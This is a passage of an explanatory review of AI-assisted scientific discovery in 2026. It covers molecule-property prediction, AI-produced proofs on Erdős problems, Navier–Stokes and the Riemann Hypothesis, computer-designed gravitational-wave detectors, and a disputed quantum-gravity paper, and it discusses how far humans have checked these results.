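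In one example, two molecules that cause mutations shared a small, strained ring called an epoxide. A similar molecule without the ring was harmless. The model identified the ring as the probable cause and another kind of side chain as often safe. Chemists had connected epoxides with mutations by the 1980s, so the principle was correct but not new.

The table shows how accurately the same language model, given different kinds of help, predicted eight properties of unfamiliar molecules, such as whether they are toxic.

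| Help given to the model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.3% |
| Principles from the web | 60.2% |
| Principles from its own knowledge | 60.7% |
| A summary of the training data | 63.3% |
| Seven examples for each prediction | 64.0% |
| Principia's hypotheses and principles | 69.8% |

These results give some support to both the reasoning view and the evidence view. Specific data helped more than anything the model already knew or could find on the web. But Principia did better than a plain summary of the training data, so how the model reasoned about the evidence mattered too.

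Kim and colleagues also used Principia to design molecules and proteins and to choose which genes to alter. It had the best average score on molecules, although an earlier system made faster progress on one of the five tasks. On one protein task, Principia matched the earlier system's final result with about 55 per cent fewer evaluations. All the results came from a benchmark rather than a laboratory, so researchers still have to show that the reduction holds in real experiments.

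Principia works out its principles separately for each task. A rule about epoxides does not help it choose a protein, and the system does not look for anything its rules have in common. OptScientist, which looks for the objective behind a set of choices, has the same limitation.

### Mathematics in 2026

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions that the owner of a website about the problems had missed. These were not new proofs, but finding them was still useful, for the same reason that Don Swanson's searches of the medical literature were.

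In 2026, a Google DeepMind system solved nine Erdős problems, two of which had been open for 56 years, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). The system used the proof checker Lean as its evaluator.

In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. Erdős believed that, for n points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. Shalyt and colleagues note that the disproof combined techniques from two fields of mathematics. OpenAI reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the disproof has already inspired further work.

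#### Fluids that break down

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can become infinite in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that one of its systems had proved that it can. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven problems, including this one.

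Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at the same time. They reached a solution in 88 hours, and formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17. The solution is a vortex that shrinks and speeds up while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026) calls using an outside force to qualify for the prize a "controversial loophole". Many people would rather know whether a fluid can break down without such a force.

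The idea behind this work was not new. Over several years, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a research programme and shown that some fluid equations break down under a rough outside force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used several language models to extend the programme and got similar results for a smooth force. They announced their results on the same day as OpenAI.

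Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's account of the dispute that followed. When Buckmaster learned that OpenAI's team was using a similar approach, he asked whether its model had been trained on the drafts he had put into an OpenAI tool. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but did not answer his question about training. It is therefore unclear how much of the approach OpenAI's system found independently.

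#### The October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published a large collection of proofs from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that many of the proofs have been formalised in Lean. News reports give different counts of the results, partly because some papers prove the same result as another paper or work out its consequences. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI's repository lists 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, from a test of roughly 4,000 problems.

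That is about nine groups of results per hundred problems. This ratio is more informative than a list of successes, but it is not quite a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Most results came from a single prompt, so the model might have solved more problems with more attempts.

One of the most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly prime numbers are spread. Under the Riemann Hypothesis, all the relevant zeros lie on one line, at ½. OpenAI's model showed that none lies beyond ⅞, according to Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques*. The model also proved a weaker limit of 11/12 by a different method. The ⅞ limit means that the standard estimate of the number of primes below 10²⁴ is off by at most roughly 10²¹, while the full hypothesis would reduce that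 to roughly 10¹².

Another result also concerns matrix multiplication. The table shows how much the work of multiplying very large matrices grows each time their width doubles.

| Method or theoretical limit | Increase in work |
|---|---|
| Usual method | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 7 times |
| AlphaEvolve's method, 2025 | 6.93 times |
| Best theoretical limit before 2026 | 5.17 times |
| OpenAI's claimed limit, October 2026 | 4.76 times |

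The last figure comes from a bound reported in The News International's *AI makes hundreds of math breakthroughs*. The bound is a huge theoretical advance, but *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that nobody has found a case in which the new method is faster in practice. The same is true of the algorithms that appear to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

#### The Riemann Hypothesis

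On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean code. He had developed it with an internal version of Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the proof builds on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement about a simpler mathematical system that resembles the whole numbers.

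Stepanov's argument relies on calculus. A formula such as x³ has a slope, 3x², but a whole number such as 8 does not, so mathematicians could not copy his proof directly. Alpöge says he found a chain of transformations that could replace the slope, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he is not yet an expert in those parts.

### How much of the mathematics people have checked

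Even when Lean accepts a proof, people have to confirm that it checked the right statement. *The Socratic PAUSE* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) adds that people have to judge what the proof explains.

In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

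The Riemann proof has stronger support. The day after its release, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two organisations that support Lean, certified the statement and proof of the classical hypothesis. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that separate tools compared the statement with the standard one and checked the proof. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize.

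The October manuscripts vary more. OpenAI has warned that those without Lean proofs may contain errors, and Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, reports that some have since been corrected or withdrawn. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that AGMAI, an advisory group of mathematicians, confirmed the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT says people should treat the claim that the model needed only one prompt as unverified until others can use the model.

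#### New methods or skilled use of old ones

Experts do not yet know in general whether the models invented new methods. In the clearest cases, the models relied heavily on known ones. For one or two thousand dollars, Claude calculated a quantity in particle physics to a precision that a specialist had set as a challenge, but the blog post *Some HEP-TH News* concludes that Claude seems to have used only known techniques. The Navier–Stokes work followed Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme, and the Riemann proof followed Stepanov's method.

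Adapting a method can still be a major discovery. Mathematicians had known for decades that Stepanov's simpler system resembled the whole numbers, but none had published a substitute for the slope that was good enough to prove the hypothesis. The substitute will be a general method if it also solves other problems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that nobody knows yet whether it does, because the proof is too long and unpolished.

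These results strongly support the reasoning view within mathematics, because the models needed no new observations. They are weaker evidence about cross-domain principles, since people had stated nearly all the problems in advance and the models could use Lean to check whether a proof was complete. Nobody has written a similar test for answers to the request "find what optimal cells and optimal power grids have in common".

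The models have also produced proofs faster than people can learn from them. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI argues that human understanding is still of the greatest importance, and asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. Tao said in an October lecture that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, according to The Indian Express's *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. A general principle could already be in the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, but nobody can apply it to another field until a person or a program extracts it.

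### Gravitational-wave detectors

Gravitational waves stretch and squeeze space by tiny amounts. Physicists detect them by sending laser light along two long arms and comparing the beams. The mirrors, lasers and filters in a detector affect one another, so the best setting for each depends on the others. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2025) searched by computer for better designs.

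The search started with a large grid of optical parts whose settings the program could change, including settings that effectively removed a part. The evaluator calculated how sensitive each design would be, given its noise and limits such as the laser power that the mirrors can withstand. Some designs could in theory observe up to 50 times the volume of space that the best earlier ones could. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, they could detect the same event up to about 3.7 times as far away.

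At first the physicists did not understand some of the strange designs. After studying them, they identified several ideas that made the designs work, including one that resembled decades-old theoretical work on reducing quantum noise. The search produced solutions to one problem, and people then worked out why those solutions succeeded.

The physics of light and mirrors is well tested, so the simulator could replace experiments. This makes the detectors a good example of intelligence alone improving a system of interacting parts. However, nobody has built these designs, and a flaw that the simulator leaves out could make them perform worse.

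### An enzyme system and four years of data

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

If the group's account is correct, Claude did not make the discovery from published knowledge alone, though it may still have made a connection the researchers had missed. To find out, someone would have to compare what the group knew before using Claude with what Claude added. A test of intelligence alone would also have to give another model the same four years of results, without any hints about what the researchers suspected.

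### A proposed theory of quantum gravity

Standard attempts to combine general relativity with quantum mechanics produce infinities that physicists can't remove. On 25 November, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI and Stanford University, posted a paper with a new approach he had developed with GPT-6 Astra over several months. According to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), he describes a way of working in which the scientist chooses the question and the physical assumptions, and AI agents help with calculations and alternative approaches.

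Chandrasekaran considers the region between a flash of light spreading out from one event and another converging on a later event. He solves the equations of gravity classically on the region's boundary before applying quantum mechanics. According to *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026), he gets a finite answer for a process in which a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, appears and disappears, while the usual approximation gives an infinite one. He also recovers the known formula for black hole entropy and, at low energies, Einstein's equations with small quantum corrections.

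Recovering known formulas is a necessary test, but many theories could pass it. One critic objects that Chandrasekaran assumes without proof that the theory gives the same results in all coordinate systems, a basic requirement of general relativity. He also has not shown that any consistent theory meets all his conditions. According to Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica*, the paper acknowledges that it covers only empty space, relies on one plausible but unproven step, and predicts nothing that can currently be measured.

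Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London thinks the paper solves none of the serious problems, though he supports a rival theory. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat* reports that he reviewed the paper using Claude, which identified more than a dozen problems. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, dismissed the paper as a publicity stunt. Nirmalya Kajuri, another physicist, was impressed by the amount of work in it, which he thinks would once have taken years.

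The case supports the evidence view better than any of the mathematical results do. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), which appeared five days before the paper, points out that physicists already have several candidate theories but lack the experiments to choose between them. An AI system would not remove that shortage by writing more candidates, but it could help if it found a theory with a consequence that existing instruments can test.

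Choosing the right assumptions is also different from proving a stated theorem. OpenAI says one of its models has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the standard account of particle physics, is mathematically sound, but a committee of physicists is still examining the proof. In Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the physicist Vishnu Jejjala explains that the theory was already known, a strategy existed and a computer could check the answer, none of which is true of quantum gravity.

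### Whether AI is moving away from principles

Shalyt and colleagues argue that AI is following the history of physics in reverse. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating cycles without knowing any laws. Kepler then found formulas for the planets' orbits, and Newton and Einstein explained such formulas with general principles. Early AI programs looked for formulas in data, whereas recent successes such as AlphaFold make excellent predictions without producing a formula.

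They divide discoveries in physics into three categories. Category A contains new solutions, predictions and devices, Category B contains new equations and laws, and Category C contains new principles or mathematical frameworks, such as calculus or general relativity. In July 2026 they could find AI examples of Categories A and B but none of Category C. They think this is because it is hard to judge which ideas are worth years of work, not because AI lacks creativity, since new ideas are easy to produce. Great physicists seldom write down how they judge this, so a model has little to learn from.

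They also think that companies make this worse by training language models in a way that rewards agreement with the consensus. Einstein worked on relativity for about a decade, at times with little support. A model that defers to most experts whenever they disagree with it would have abandoned the project.

The best reply is that principles often come after solutions. Kepler's formulas came before Newton's explanation of them. Maxwell reached his equations for electricity and magnetism by imagining spinning vortices, which physicists later discarded. An opaque result from an AI system could likewise lead to a principle. Shalyt and colleagues themselves describe such a case. Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when one polynomial formula can undo another. The counterexample was hard to understand at first, but researchers later explained it geometrically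 and generalised it.

AI systems are also finding formulas again. In early 2026 four physicists were stuck on a problem about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it in 12 hours, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). The physicists checked the calculations by hand. Shalyt and colleagues accept that the trend towards prediction without formulas reflects developers' choices, so developers could reverse it.

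The reply is convincing about the trend but less so about the missing category. People wrote the explanations of the Jacobian counterexample and the gravitational-wave detectors. People also chose the gluon problem. The proofs from September to November came after the July paper and might contain a new mathematical framework, but nobody has yet identified one that other fields can use.

Shalyt and colleagues suggest training one model on measurements from many sciences. If the model had to use the same internal description to predict both planetary orbits and how gravity bends light, it might have to learn what the two have in common. Early models that combine several kinds of scientific data already exist, although the paper reports no new principle from them. Such a model might learn only shortcuts, as the network that predicted orbits did.
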